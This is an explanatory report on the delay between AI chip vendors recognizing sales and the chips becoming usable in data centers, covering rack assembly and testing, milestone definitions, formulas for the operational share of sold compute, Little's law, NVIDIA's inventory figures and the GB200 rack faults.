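# The delay between shipping AI chips and running them in data centers

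## From shipped chip to usable compute

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kinds are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Most are installed in data centers, where cloud companies use them for their own products or rent them to AI developers. Analysts estimating the AI industry's computing power often start from chip vendors' sales. Sales exceed the number of chips in use, because a chip counted as sold may go unused for weeks or months. It may not be installed in a server yet, or it may be in a warehouse or in a rack that has no power yet.

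The sold stock is all the accelerators on which vendors have recognized revenue up to a given date. The operating stock is all the accelerators that are installed, powered and available for work. The operational share is the operating stock divided by the sold stock or, for a single company, by the stock that the company owns. The deployment lag is the time between when the vendor recognizes revenue on a chip and when the chip is available for work. Its length is disputed, with published figures and claims ranging from a few weeks to several years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that detailed evidence on the lag is lacking, and attributes the delay mainly to assembling servers and installing them in data centers.

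### From wafer to finished rack

NVIDIA's GB300 generation of GPUs illustrates the whole route from shipped chip to usable compute. These GPUs run inside the GB300 NVL72, a rack-scale system, which is a cabinet that customers buy and run as one machine. QCT, the cloud hardware arm of the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta, describes it as a fully liquid-cooled platform of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs (general-purpose processors). A GPU normally can't be used until the cabinet around it is complete.

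NVIDIA designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Review* (2026), foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan produce the silicon wafers, while SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. A packaging technology called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) then joins processor and memory in one unit. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity can halt production, so NVIDIA sometimes pays premiums or deposits to secure them. Such a shortage delays the sale, so it doesn't add to the deployment lag.

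Next, contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test NVIDIA's products, including the boards that carry the GPUs. A missing component or a failed test can delay a board. NVIDIA may transfer ownership of the GPU soon afterwards, since it sells modules and subsystems as well as complete racks. Many of its direct customers are server makers, which build accelerators into servers and racks. Some are original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), which sell under their own brands. Others are original design manufacturers (ODMs), which design and build machines that other companies sell under their own names or install in their own data centers.

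NVIDIA records revenue when control of the product passes to its customer. If that customer is a server maker, the GPU counts as sold before any cloud company has it, and perhaps before it is part of a working server. Epoch AI says that chip vendors in general may deliver to an intermediary.

The server maker fits the board into a compute tray, which is one server in the rack. A GB300 rack holds 18 compute trays with four GPUs each. Nine switch trays carry NVLink, the connection that lets the 72 GPUs exchange data at high speed, and up to eight power shelves supply electricity to the trays. The server maker holds the GPUs throughout assembly, and a late switch tray or power shelf can leave 72 finished GPUs idle, just as a late GPU could.

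Server makers test their machines in the factory before shipping them. The industry calls a complete single server "L10" and a complete rack "L11". QCT had both in system testing in August 2025 and planned its first GB300 shipment for about the same time. ASUS, another Taiwanese server maker, has described its tests for the GB300's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Its engineers check the hardware, firmware and remote-management functions, then switch the power on and off repeatedly and run the machine under heavy load. They also run NVIDIA's diagnostic tools and measure data transfer between GPUs. If a machine fails at any layer of testing, engineers must find the cause, repair it and test again before moving to the next layer, so the time a rack spends in the factory depends partly on how many faults it has.

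Lenovo likewise retests its GB300 racks as whole units, so that customers can install them directly. Some makers also test groups of racks together before delivery. Supermicro offers such groups as "L12" clusters, according to its *Rack Scale Solutions for Modern Data Centers*. This moves testing from the data center to the factory, so it may shorten the installation time that a cloud company reports without shortening the deployment lag by as much, or at all.

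### From the loading dock to the user

A carrier then takes the rack to the buyer. ASUS says a Vera Rubin rack weighs roughly two tons, and it ships the rack in anti-vibration packaging on air-cushioned transport because damage to the cooling pipes or connectors would invalidate the factory tests. Limited transport capacity or a site that cannot receive the load can delay delivery.

If the data center is not ready, the rack goes into staging, which means it is stored near the site until it can be installed. By then, the cloud company usually owns the GPUs. The racks need a warm shell, a finished building with power and cooling in place, and a shortage of power or cooling can prolong the wait. Epoch AI acknowledges that customers may also temporarily buy chips they cannot yet install to secure future supply, but expects this to become irrational or unaffordable if it continues.

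Installation begins when technicians move the rack into position and connect it to power, the network and the building's liquid-cooling loop. The cloud company is in charge, although NVIDIA's *Segment Information* mentions that some direct customers hire outside integrators to complete their build. Liquid cooling removes about 90% of the heat from Lenovo's version of the rack, so the rack cannot run without a working liquid loop, even if the hall has electricity. The rack is energized once it has enough live power to run.

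Server racks can pass factory tests and still fail in the data center, as happened with the GB200, the generation before the GB300. According to Tom's Hardware's *Large scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September*, which relied on the trade paper DigiTimes, the quick-connect fittings in the GB200's cooling system tended to leak in data centers despite factory stress tests. Operators responded with localized shutdowns and extensive leak testing. Epoch AI cites reports that rack heating problems delayed many GB200 deployments in early 2025, after cloud companies had received the servers. It knows of no comparable problems with the GB300.

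The operator then commissions the cluster, testing its power, cooling, network and servers before handing it to users. NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* begins with racks already in position and with the power infrastructure, and much work remains after that. NVIDIA's installation guide for GB200 and GB300 racks covers power-on, firmware updates, network configuration and the software that schedules users' jobs. Each compute tray also needs a record in the management system, with addresses on the management, storage and computing networks, as NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* describes. Each tray has four connections to the computing network alone, or 72 per rack, and one bad cable or wrong address can take a tray out of service.

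Testing then moves from single servers to racks, and later to several racks at once. NVIDIA's automated baseline tests check processors, memory, storage, network connections and firmware versions. They also include performance benchmarks, one of which runs a large language model. During this testing, the cloud company has the GPUs but may be unable to offer them to customers. If a customer has contracted for a whole cluster, the first racks to pass may have to wait until the last ones pass.

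The final step is handover to users. The operator documents the system, confirms its performance and accepts it, after which users can send work to the GPUs. These users may be outside developers who rent the capacity or research teams in the same company. Unfinished security settings or a dispute over test results can delay acceptance even when the hardware is fully installed and running.

### Five events and several clocks

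News reports and company statements often treat the words for these milestones as interchangeable. They refer to different events.

| Event | What has happened | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped | The GPU has left a factory, either as a board or inside a finished rack | Rack assembly, if it left as a board; otherwise transport and everything after it |
| Delivered | A buyer has received it; the buyer may be a server maker or a cloud company | Rack assembly or a building that is ready |
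| Installed | Its rack stands in position in a data center | Live power, coolant, network, tests |
| Energized | The rack has enough live power to run | Network, firmware, acceptance tests |
| Available to customers | The operator has handed it over | Nothing, even if no job is running |

The reported lag depends heavily on the event from which it is counted. Suppose a server maker takes a GPU from NVIDIA on March 1, and NVIDIA books the revenue. The finished rack reaches a cloud company on May 10, stays in storage until technicians install it on June 20, and becomes available to customers on July 20. The deployment lag is 141 days, but the cloud company could truthfully report 71 days, counting from delivery, and an installation contractor could report 30, counting from installation.

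The start of the lag also depends on how the chip is sold. If the cloud company had bought the complete rack directly from NVIDIA, the revenue date would have been in May and the deployment lag would have been about half as long, but the GPU would still have started work on the same day in July. The average lag can therefore change because NVIDIA changes what it sells and to whom, even if no data center gets chips running any faster. The start is harder to determine for some other chips. Epoch AI relies on Amazon's own disclosures for Trainium and on third-party estimates for the Chinese company Huawei, and considers it unclear whether those counts describe sold or deployed chips.

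Companies measure deployment time over different intervals. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA GPUs, has given an installation time that runs from delivery until the hardware starts to earn money, so it excludes the server maker's work. ASUS reports a deployment time of about 30 minutes for a GB200 or GB300 rack, which covers only the automated set-up of the operating system and cluster software. It does not measure the full deployment lag because it leaves out manufacture, transport, storage and plumbing.

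Some measures of delay extend beyond the deployment lag. *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, a blog post by Alderson from the end of 2025, starts one measure when TSMC finishes the chip, before NVIDIA has sold it. Another covers the time from when a chip powers on in a data center to the end of a training run, which Alderson guesses is at least six months. This second interval is needed to estimate when new hardware will lead to better AI models, but it doesn't belong in an estimate of operating stock because the chips are already running during training.

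### Available, busy and how to count

Operating stock differs from utilization, the share of available computing capacity that is doing work at a given time. A GPU that has passed acceptance is part of the operating stock even when it has no job to run. Epoch AI also counts the chips available to a developer, accepting that some may occasionally be idle, and does not model how busy they are. During commissioning, a GPU may run benchmarks at full load for days, but it is still outside the operating stock because no user can reach it. A chip that breaks down after handover leaves the operating stock until someone repairs it, but its deployment lag ended when it first became available.

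Reports of "idle GPUs" can refer to unused chips in a working cluster or to chips in storage. Idle chips in a working cluster point to weak demand or poor scheduling, and a new customer could use them at once. Chips in storage can't be used until a building is ready for them.

Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), based on NVIDIA's older H100 GPU. Epoch AI divides a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. By this measure, a GB300 GPU equals about 2.5 H100e, a full NVL72 rack about 180, and an Amazon Trainium2 chip about two-thirds of one. These ratings are theoretical maximums and ignore differences in memory and networking. Chips on their way to a data center tend to be the newest and fastest, so the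 backlog is a larger share of the sold stock when measured in H100e than in number of chips.

Data center capacity is usually measured in watts. IT power is the power drawn by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and electrical losses; Epoch AI uses the equipment's peak draw. It allots 1,944 watts of server power to each GB300 GPU, or about 140 kilowatts per rack, and typically adds 14% for other computing equipment. At that rate, 100 megawatts of IT power can support about 45,000 GB300 GPUs. Epoch AI allows for total facility power of 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power, so a facility that consumes 100 megawatts in total could support about 27,000 to 41,000.

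## How a delay changes the count of operating chips

The simplest way to estimate operating stock is to assume that every chip has the same deployment lag and use the sold stock from one lag earlier. With a three-month lag, the operating stock on December 31 equals the sold stock on September 30, and chips sold from October to December are not yet operating.

The size of the correction depends on how fast sales are growing. Let G be the factor by which the sold stock grows in a year, and L the lag in years. The sold stock L years ago was today's stock divided by G to the power of L, which gives:

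operational share = 1 ÷ G^L = G^(−L)

Suppose that vendors have sold 9 million H100e to date and that this total triples every year. The total was 6.8 million three months ago, 5.2 million six months ago and 3 million a year ago. The share in operation is therefore 76% with a lag of one quarter, 58% with two quarters and 33% with a full year. An analyst who counted all 9 million as running would overstate the operating stock by 32%, 73% or 200%, respectively.

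| Deployment lag | Operational share if sold stock doubles each year (G = 2) | If it grows 2.5 times (G = 2.5) | If it triples (G = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| One quarter | 84% | 80% | 76% |
| Two quarters | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| One year | 50% | 40% | 33% |

The same delay matters more when growth is fast, because more of the chips are new. If the total number of chips sold triples in a year, two-thirds of them were sold within that year, compared with half if the total doubles. If vendors had instead sold the same number every month for four years, then with a three-month delay, 94% of the chips would be operating.

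### How well the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that no chips are retired and that the stock of chips sold grows exponentially, by the same factor in every period of equal length.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the global stock of AI computing power, measured in H100e, tripled in 2025. With quarterly sales estimates, an analyst can calculate the effect of a lag directly, without assuming a growth rate. Epoch AI published such estimates for NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei in January 2026. The medians add up to 16.5 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025, compared with 12.6 million three months earlier, 9.6 million six months earlier and 5.0 million a year earlier. Lags of one quarter, two quarters and one year would mean that 76%, 58% and 30% of the sold stock was operating by then. The first two figures match the formula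 for G = 3, and the third is slightly lower because the stock grew 3.3 times over those 12 months.

The match is worse for other dates. At the end of 2024, the same data give 72% for a lag of one quarter and 53% for two, because the stock was growing faster then. Part of that faster growth appears only because the figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024. The quarterly data also can't show differences of a few weeks. Many of the underlying figures follow companies' fiscal quarters, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* fits them to calendar quarters by assuming constant sales within each reporting period.

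Sales growth has slowed since 2023. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the factor for 2023 at roughly six. These are growth rates for new sales, while G is the growth of the accumulated stock. The two rates are equal under steady exponential growth, but when sales growth slows, stock growth falls only gradually. The stock could therefore triple in 2025 while quarterly sales grew more slowly than that. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the annual growth of computing capacity at a factor of 2.6. The table's middle column is probably the better guide to late 2026, and the right-hand column to 2025.

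An error in the growth rate usually affects the operational share less than an error in the lag. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that sales had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At a one-quarter lag, the operational share is 78% if G is 2.7 and 70% if G is 4.1. With G at 3.3, doubling the lag to two quarters lowers the share from 74% to 55%.

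The growth rate must also be in the same unit as the stock. OpenAI's data center power tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about four times a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. If the stock of chips purchased for OpenAI's use had grown at the same rates, a one-quarter lag would have left 24% of the purchased power capacity not yet running, but 29% of the purchased computing power.

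Retirements make little difference as long as growth stays fast. Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely for an NVIDIA data center chip. If every chip retired after three years of service, the operating stock would be smaller by the fraction G^(−3), which is 4% for G = 3 and 13% for G = 2. With a one-quarter lag, the operational share would fall from 76% to 73% for G = 3 and from 84% to 74% for G = 2. Retirements would therefore need a separate correction if growth slowed to a doubling each year and chips lasted only three years.

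### When some chips wait longer than others

Deployment lags vary from rack to rack, so an analyst can group the sold chips by lag and apply the formula to each group. The overall operational share is then the average of G^(−L) across all chips, weighted by computing power. This holds only if the mix of short and long lags stays the same over time.

Epoch AI gives a deliberately extreme example, in which two-thirds of chips spend a year in storage and the remaining third start work almost at once. It does not calculate the operating stock, but the formula can be used to do so. If the sold stock is again 9 million H100e and triples each year, the fast third is 3 million, all in operation. The slow two-thirds are 6 million, of which only the 2 million sold at least a year ago are running. The operating stock is therefore 5 million, or 56% of the sold stock.

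Applying the typical lag of one year to every chip would give only 3 million, or 33%. Applying the mean lag in this example, eight months, gives 4.3 million, or 48%, which is still too low. A single lag of about 6.4 months would give the right answer.

Applying the mean lag to every chip underestimates the operational share because each additional month of waiting removes fewer chips than the month before. At G = 3, raising the lag from zero to one year takes 67 out of every 100 H100e out of operation. Raising it from one year to two removes only another 22, because vendors sold much less in that earlier year. If all chips wait six months, the operational share is 58%. If half start immediately and the other half wait a year, the mean lag is still six months, but the share is 67%. Starting half the chips sooner adds more from recent, large sales than delaying the other half removes from older,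 smaller ones. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, and it holds for any spread of lags as long as the stock is growing.

The size of the error depends on how widely the lags vary. If half the chips take one month and half take five, the true share is 77%, compared with 76% from the mean of three months. The error is larger when a small group of chips has very long lags. If 90% of chips take two months and 10% take two years, the true share is 76%, but the mean lag of 4.2 months gives 68% and the median lag of two months gives 83%. The mean always underestimates the share, whereas a median or "typical" lag can err in either direction. It gave too low a share in Epoch AI's example, where most chips had long lags, and it gives too high a share here, where most have short ones.

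A report that some hardware has waited for years is little help in estimating how many chips are operating unless it also gives the amount of hardware. If 10% of the computing power sold never came into service, the operational share would be at most ten percentage points lower than if those chips had started immediately.

Sales growth also distorts lags measured at installation. In Epoch AI's example, the slow chips that start running today were sold a year ago, when sales were a third of their current level. So only two slow chips start today for every three fast ones, even though vendors sell twice as many slow chips as fast ones. The mean lag among newly started chips would be 4.8 months, compared with 8 months for all chips sold. Surveys of completed installations therefore tend to understate the lag, and they also omit chips that never start.

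### Constant and lengthening lags

A constant lag lowers the operating stock without changing its growth rate. If the total number of chips sold triples every year and each chip starts running three months after it is sold, the number of operating chips also triples every year. On a chart, the curve for operating chips has the same shape as the curve for sold chips, shifted three months to the right. An analyst interested only in growth can use sales data without correction while growth is steady. When sales growth changes, growth in the operating stock changes three months later.

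Sales growth is a misleading measure of growth in operating chips when the lag changes. Suppose the lag rises from one quarter to two during a year in which the stock of chips sold triples from 3 million to 9 million H100e. At the start of the year, 76% of the 3 million is in operation, or 2.3 million. At the end, 58% of the 9 million is in operation, or 5.2 million. The operating stock has grown by a factor of 2.3 over the year, which is about as much as the sold stock grows in nine months.

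In general, if the sold stock grows by a factor of G in a year while the lag lengthens by D years, the operating stock grows by a factor of G^(1−D). Here G is 3 and D is a quarter, so the operating stock grows by a factor of 3^0.75, or about 2.3. If the lag rose by a full year in one year, the operating stock would not grow at all, because no new chips would come into service. If the lag instead fell from two quarters to one while the sold stock tripled, the operating stock would grow by a factor of 3.9, and sales would understate the growth in usable computing power.

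This effect lasts only while the lag is changing. Once the lag settles at two quarters, the operating stock triples each year again, but it stays three months behind where it would otherwise have been. The lag would have to lengthen by another quarter every year for the operating stock to keep growing 2.3 times a year while the sold stock tripled. The operational share would then fall from 76% to 58% in the first year, 44% in the second and 33% in the third.

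A technical fault in a new product can cause a temporary rise of this kind. Epoch AI infers from the heating problems with GB200 racks that the ratio of deployed to sold computing power was unusually low in the first half of 2025. Because the fault affected the newest chips, an estimate using the average lag for older generations would have been too high for the operating stock at that time. As operators fixed the racks and brought the backlog online, the operating stock would have grown faster than sales.

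### Estimating the wait from the amount of waiting hardware

Sometimes the amount of hardware in storage or under installation is known, but the length of the wait is not. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, relates the two. *Little's Law and Related Results* (Wolff, 2011) states that the average number of customers in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average waiting time. For chips, this means the amount of hardware waiting equals the rate at which vendors sell it multiplied by the average deployment lag. If vendors sell 1 million H100e a month and each chip waits three months, 3 million H100e are waiting at any time.

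The law is useful because two of its terms are often easy to estimate when the third is not. A textbook chapter titled *Little's Law* illustrates this with a wine collector who keeps about 160 bottles and buys 96 a year. Dividing 160 by 96 shows that a bottle stays in the cellar for an average of 20 months. The collector doesn't need to record when each bottle came or went, or know the order in which bottles leave. An analyst could likewise estimate the average wait for chips without tracking individual racks from factory to data center.

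If every chip has the same lag between sale and operation, the chips waiting today are the ones sold during the most recent lag. Multiplying today's sales rate by the lag gives the number of waiting chips if sales are steady. If sales are rising, this overestimates the number, because the average sales rate during the lag was lower than today's.

For steady exponential growth, the exact expression is:

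hardware waiting = current annual sales × (1 − G^(−L)) ÷ ln G

where ln G is the natural logarithm of G, about 1.10 for a tripling. As growth slows toward zero, the expression approaches the ordinary rule, sales multiplied by lag. The table applies both versions to current sales of 1 million H100e a month, with the sold stock tripling each year.

| Deployment lag | Waiting hardware by the steady-state rule | Waiting hardware with growth |
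|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3.0 million H100e | 2.6 million H100e |
| Two quarters | 6.0 million H100e | 4.6 million H100e |
| One year | 12.0 million H100e | 7.3 million H100e |

An analyst who works backward from the waiting hardware to the lag makes the opposite error and underestimates the lag. Dividing the 2.6 million H100e waiting by current sales of 1 million a month gives 2.6 months, when the true lag is three. With a one-year lag, the same method gives 7.3 months. Dividing instead by average monthly sales over the past year, as an analyst using annual accounts might do, overestimates the lag. That average is only about 610,000 H100e a month, so a true lag of three months appears as 4.3.

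A safer method is to add up sales backward from today until the total equals the waiting hardware. If 2.6 million H100e are waiting and vendors sold 2.6 million in the past three months, the lag is three months, whatever the growth rate was. The result is exact if all chips have the same lag, but it is approximate when lags vary and can be well below the mean. In Epoch AI's example, 4 million of the 9 million H100e are waiting, which equals the last 6.4 months of sales, but the mean lag is eight months.

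Even without growth, a single measurement of the stock of waiting chips gives an uncertain estimate of the wait. *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* points out that the theory concerns long-run averages or systems in a stable state, while real measurements cover a limited period and meet neither condition. It recommends treating the calculated wait as a statistical estimate with a confidence interval. For example, one large delivery of chips just before the end of a quarter could raise the measured stock, and therefore the calculated wait, even if no rack took longer to install.

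## What chip vendors and server makers report

Chip vendors and server makers publish the value of their inventories every quarter. A chip in NVIDIA's inventory is unsold, so its deployment lag hasn't begun and it doesn't affect the operational share. Once a server maker buys the chip, it is part of the sold stock, so any time it spends on a factory floor in Taiwan or Texas reduces the operational share.

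### What NVIDIA's inventory contains

NVIDIA held $25.8 billion of inventory on April 26, 2026, according to its quarterly filing with US securities regulators, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Raw materials made up $6.6 billion, partly finished products $9.9 billion and finished goods $9.2 billion. NVIDIA had not yet recorded revenue on any of this inventory, so an analyst who starts from NVIDIA's sales has already excluded these chips, while one who starts from TSMC's chip output needs to subtract them.

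The date of payment is a poor guide to the date of sale. Some customers pay in advance, and NVIDIA holds the money as deferred revenue until it delivers. Such advances accounted for $1.6 billion of its $81.6 billion revenue in the quarter to April 2026, compared with $6.0 billion of $44.1 billion a year earlier. Most customers pay after the sale, and they now take longer. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* puts unpaid bills at 60 days of sales in July 2026, up from 45 days in April, and attributes the rise to longer payment terms for some large customers with strong credit.

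Inventory values are also hard to compare with revenue, because NVIDIA records inventory at cost. At its average profit margin that quarter, the $9.2 billion of finished goods would have sold for about $37 billion, or 45% of the quarter's revenue. Some of those goods were networking equipment, gaming GPUs and other products. Data center products brought in 92% of revenue, but the filing does not give their share of the inventory.

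Days of inventory is a standard measure that avoids the problem, since it compares inventory with the cost of the goods sold. For the 13-week quarter to April 2026:

days of inventory = $25.8 billion ÷ $20.5 billion × 91 = 115 days

Finished goods account for 41 of those days, partly finished products for 44 and raw materials for 30. The calculation again uses Little's law, with dollars in place of chips. The result is an average across all of NVIDIA's products, and it covers everything from memory bought for future products to finished GPUs about to ship.

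| Quarter ending | Inventory | Cost of revenue | Days of inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26, 2025 | $19.8 billion | $15.2 billion | 119 |
| April 26, 2026 | $25.8 billion | $20.5 billion | 115 |
| July 26, 2026 | $31.6 billion | $24.1 billion | 119 |
| October 25, 2026 | $39.7 billion | $29.2 billion | 124 |

The inventory figure for October 2025 comes from Game Industry Library (2025), and the one for October 2026 comes from Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of company filings. The cost of revenue for both quarters is calculated from the revenue and gross margins NVIDIA reported in November 2026.

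NVIDIA's inventory and sales both doubled in a year, and days of inventory rose by only five, so the larger inventory doesn't necessarily mean that unsold chips are piling up. NVIDIA attributes part of the recent increase in inventory to preparing to introduce Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB300, in the quarter that began in late July.

Rising sales make the wait look longer than it is. The April 2026 inventory was worth about as much as the goods NVIDIA sold over the next 96 days, not 115. Write-downs can distort the measure much more. In the quarter to April 2025, NVIDIA's days of inventory were about 59, but its cost of revenue that quarter included a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips, which it had designed for China and could no longer freely export. Without the charge, the figure is about 80 days. So inventory did grow faster than sales between April and October 2025, and it has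 roughly kept pace with them since.

### Who takes delivery

NVIDIA's direct customers include cloud companies, AI model makers, server makers, distributors and system integrators. NVIDIA doesn't publish the share that goes to each group, and that share determines how much assembly work falls within the deployment lag. If the stock of sold chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and every chip goes through a server maker, six weeks there would keep 10% of that stock out of operation. If half the chips took that route, it would be about 5%.

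Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of NVIDIA's revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Together, that is about $78 billion. In April 2026, three direct customers accounted for 64% of the money customers owed NVIDIA. If the largest buyers are manufacturers, much of the early part of the lag depends on a few companies' assembly lines.

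Some evidence suggests that many of NVIDIA's chips go to server manufacturers first. Epoch AI cites a 2023 article, which predates the NVL72, estimating that complete servers packaged by NVIDIA brought in only 20% of its data center revenue from H100-era products. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro would have assembled or sold most of the rest. NVIDIA attributes 76% of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan to end customers in the United States and Europe. Most of the chips behind that revenue therefore still had to change owners at least once, and probably be shipped overseas, after NVIDIA counted them as sold.

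The share of NVIDIA's revenue from customers headquartered outside the United States, including those in Taiwan, fell from 48% in fiscal 2024 to 31% in fiscal 2026. This shift could come from more direct sales to American cloud companies, which would shorten the average deployment lag. It could also come from more sales to Dell and Supermicro, which are also American but still have to build the servers. The figures don't separate these two kinds of sales.

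Channel inventory is goods that a vendor has sold to intermediaries but that have not yet reached the end customer. NVIDIA's accounts don't show it. In a lawsuit over statements made in 2017 and 2018, shareholders allege that NVIDIA and its executives misled them about channel inventory and about how much cryptocurrency mining was driving demand for GPUs. A federal court certified the case as a class action in March 2026, and NVIDIA has asked permission to appeal. The allegations are unproven and concern a different market, but the dispute centers on the same gap between what NVIDIA has sold and what users have received.

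Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch AI estimates TPU numbers from Broadcom's revenue, so it counts a TPU as sold when Google buys it to use or rent out. No server maker buys it first, although someone still has to build it into a rack. Epoch AI estimates AMD's chip numbers from AMD's revenue, as it does with NVIDIA, and the same uncertainty about intermediaries applies. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon, unusually, publishes both the number of units it produced and the number it sold in 2025. These figures show its unsold production directly, but only for all its products combined.

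### Reading a server maker's inventory

A server maker's inventory is closer to what an analyst needs, because most of the accelerators in it already count as sold. The analyst must first convert the inventory's dollar value into chips. Epoch AI collected published price estimates for a GB200 NVL72 rack, which range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. At $3 million each, $1 billion buys 333 racks containing about 24,000 GPUs, or about 61,000 H100e.

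Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to 16.5 million H100s (H100e) had been sold by the end of September 2025. For racks at server makers to account for 10% of that total, those companies would have needed to hold about $27 billion of finished GB200 racks between them, in addition to their other inventory. Unfinished racks would tie up almost as much money, because the GPUs are most of the cost. HSBC estimated the price of a GB200 module, which has two GPUs and a CPU, at $60,000 to $70,000. The 36 modules in a rack would then cost $2.2 million to $2.5 million, compared with HSBC's estimate of $2.6 million for the whole rack.

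A server maker's days of inventory can still overstate how long an AI rack waits. Suppose that AI racks make up three-quarters of a company's cost of sales and pass through its factories in 30 days. The other quarter is ordinary servers, spare memory and other parts, which stay for 90 days. The company would report 45 days of inventory, 50% longer than the racks actually take. Stocking up on memory during a shortage would raise the figure further, even if the company delivered every AI rack on schedule.

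Some accelerators never appear in a server maker's inventory. A cloud company can buy the GPUs itself and send them to an outside integrator for assembly. The cloud company still owns the GPUs, so the integrator's accounts might show only cables, cabinets and power shelves while thousands of GPUs sit in its factory.

A server maker can also remove finished racks from its inventory through a bill-and-hold sale, in which the customer buys goods that the seller continues to store. US accounting rules allow the seller to record revenue on such a sale if there is a substantive reason for the arrangement, such as a customer's request. The goods must also be set aside for that customer and ready to ship, and the seller must be unable to use them or send them to anyone else. A cloud company whose data center is late has a reason to ask for this. If the server maker agreed, it would record the revenue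 while the racks stayed in the same warehouse. The sold stock would not change, because NVIDIA had already sold the GPUs. A bill-and-hold sale by NVIDIA would add chips to the sold stock before they shipped.

A fall in server makers' inventories is weak evidence that racks have reached working data centers. A rise could mean that customers' sites are behind schedule, that a component is missing, or that the server maker has just received a large delivery of GPUs for the next quarter's orders.

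### The GB200 rack problems

The GB200 is the clearest case of chips being sold before the hardware was usable. It belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which went on sale in late 2024, and most Blackwell GPUs went into the 72-GPU rack. Overheating and coolant leaks appeared in the racks at data centers, after NVIDIA had sold the GPUs.

NVIDIA's sales showed little sign of this. According to Epoch AI's summary of its results, Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025, about a third of data center revenue. In the next quarter it brought in roughly $24 billion, nearly 70% of revenue from data center computing products.

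These figures set an upper limit on how much computing power the problem could have left idle. Epoch AI assumes an average price of $33,000 to $42,000 for each GB200 GPU. At that price, the $35 billion of Blackwell revenue would represent about 950,000 GPUs, enough to fill 13,000 racks and equivalent to 2.4 million H100e of computing power. The total stock sold by the end of April 2025 was about 10.6 million H100e, if it grew steadily between Epoch AI's estimates for March and June. So even if no Blackwell GPUs had been working by then, the operational share would have been 23 percentage points lower than if all of them had been.

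The extra loss caused by the faults was smaller, because with an ordinary lag of one quarter, the GPUs sold from February to April would not have been running yet anyway. Only those sold by January were overdue, about 750,000 H100e or 7% of the sold stock. The real loss must have been lower still, because some racks worked and some Blackwell GPUs went into smaller servers. The faults could also have delayed later deliveries, but they probably changed the global count by a few percent.

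It is less clear when the trouble eased. Epoch AI infers that an unusually small share of sold computing power was deployed in the first half of 2025. Sales of the older Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, rose again in the quarter to July, after NVIDIA had described the move to Blackwell as nearly complete. Customers may have wanted machines they could install without trouble, but it is equally possible that they bought whatever was available. By July, sales of the GB300 generation of chips had reached tens of billions of dollars, and in the following quarter that generation made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. The GB300 uses the same 72-GPU format, so buyers were evidently still willing to order liquid-cooled racks.

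NVIDIA's warranty accounts also suggest an improvement. In the quarter to April 2025, NVIDIA set aside $870 million for product returns and repairs, equal to 2.0% of revenue. A year later it set aside $330 million, or 0.4%, although revenue had nearly doubled. Both amounts related mainly to the division that sells data center products. The timing is consistent with an improvement in the GB200, but NVIDIA does not link the $870 million to that product, and a company can revise such provisions for other reasons.

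Reports on Vera Rubin have so far been favorable. In August 2026, Verdict reported that NVIDIA had Vera Rubin racks operating at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. By November, the NVL72 version was shipping to the same five companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The August report is better evidence that the racks work, because it describes them as operating and not just shipped. However, neither report gives a number of racks, and both could be true if there were only a few early racks with NVIDIA's engineers on site. The GB200's faults appeared when customers installed racks in large numbers, and customers have only just begun to do that with Vera Rubin.

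### Buying before a chip is needed

A cloud company may take delivery early because it fears that it won't get chips later. Longer payment terms make this cheaper. According to Insider, the amount customers owed NVIDIA had risen to $81 billion by October 2026, or about 64 days of sales. A customer with 60 days to pay could store a rack for two months before paying for it. These figures don't show that customers are doing this, and the same terms would also suit a company that wants its racks to earn money before payment is due.

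Large orders are not evidence of stockpiling either. In August 2026, NVIDIA announced in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, would deploy another 2 million GPUs by July 2028. Spread evenly over those two years, that is 250,000 a quarter. The sold stock excludes GPUs that AWS has ordered but not received, so adding all 2 million at once would count chips that TSMC may not make until 2028.

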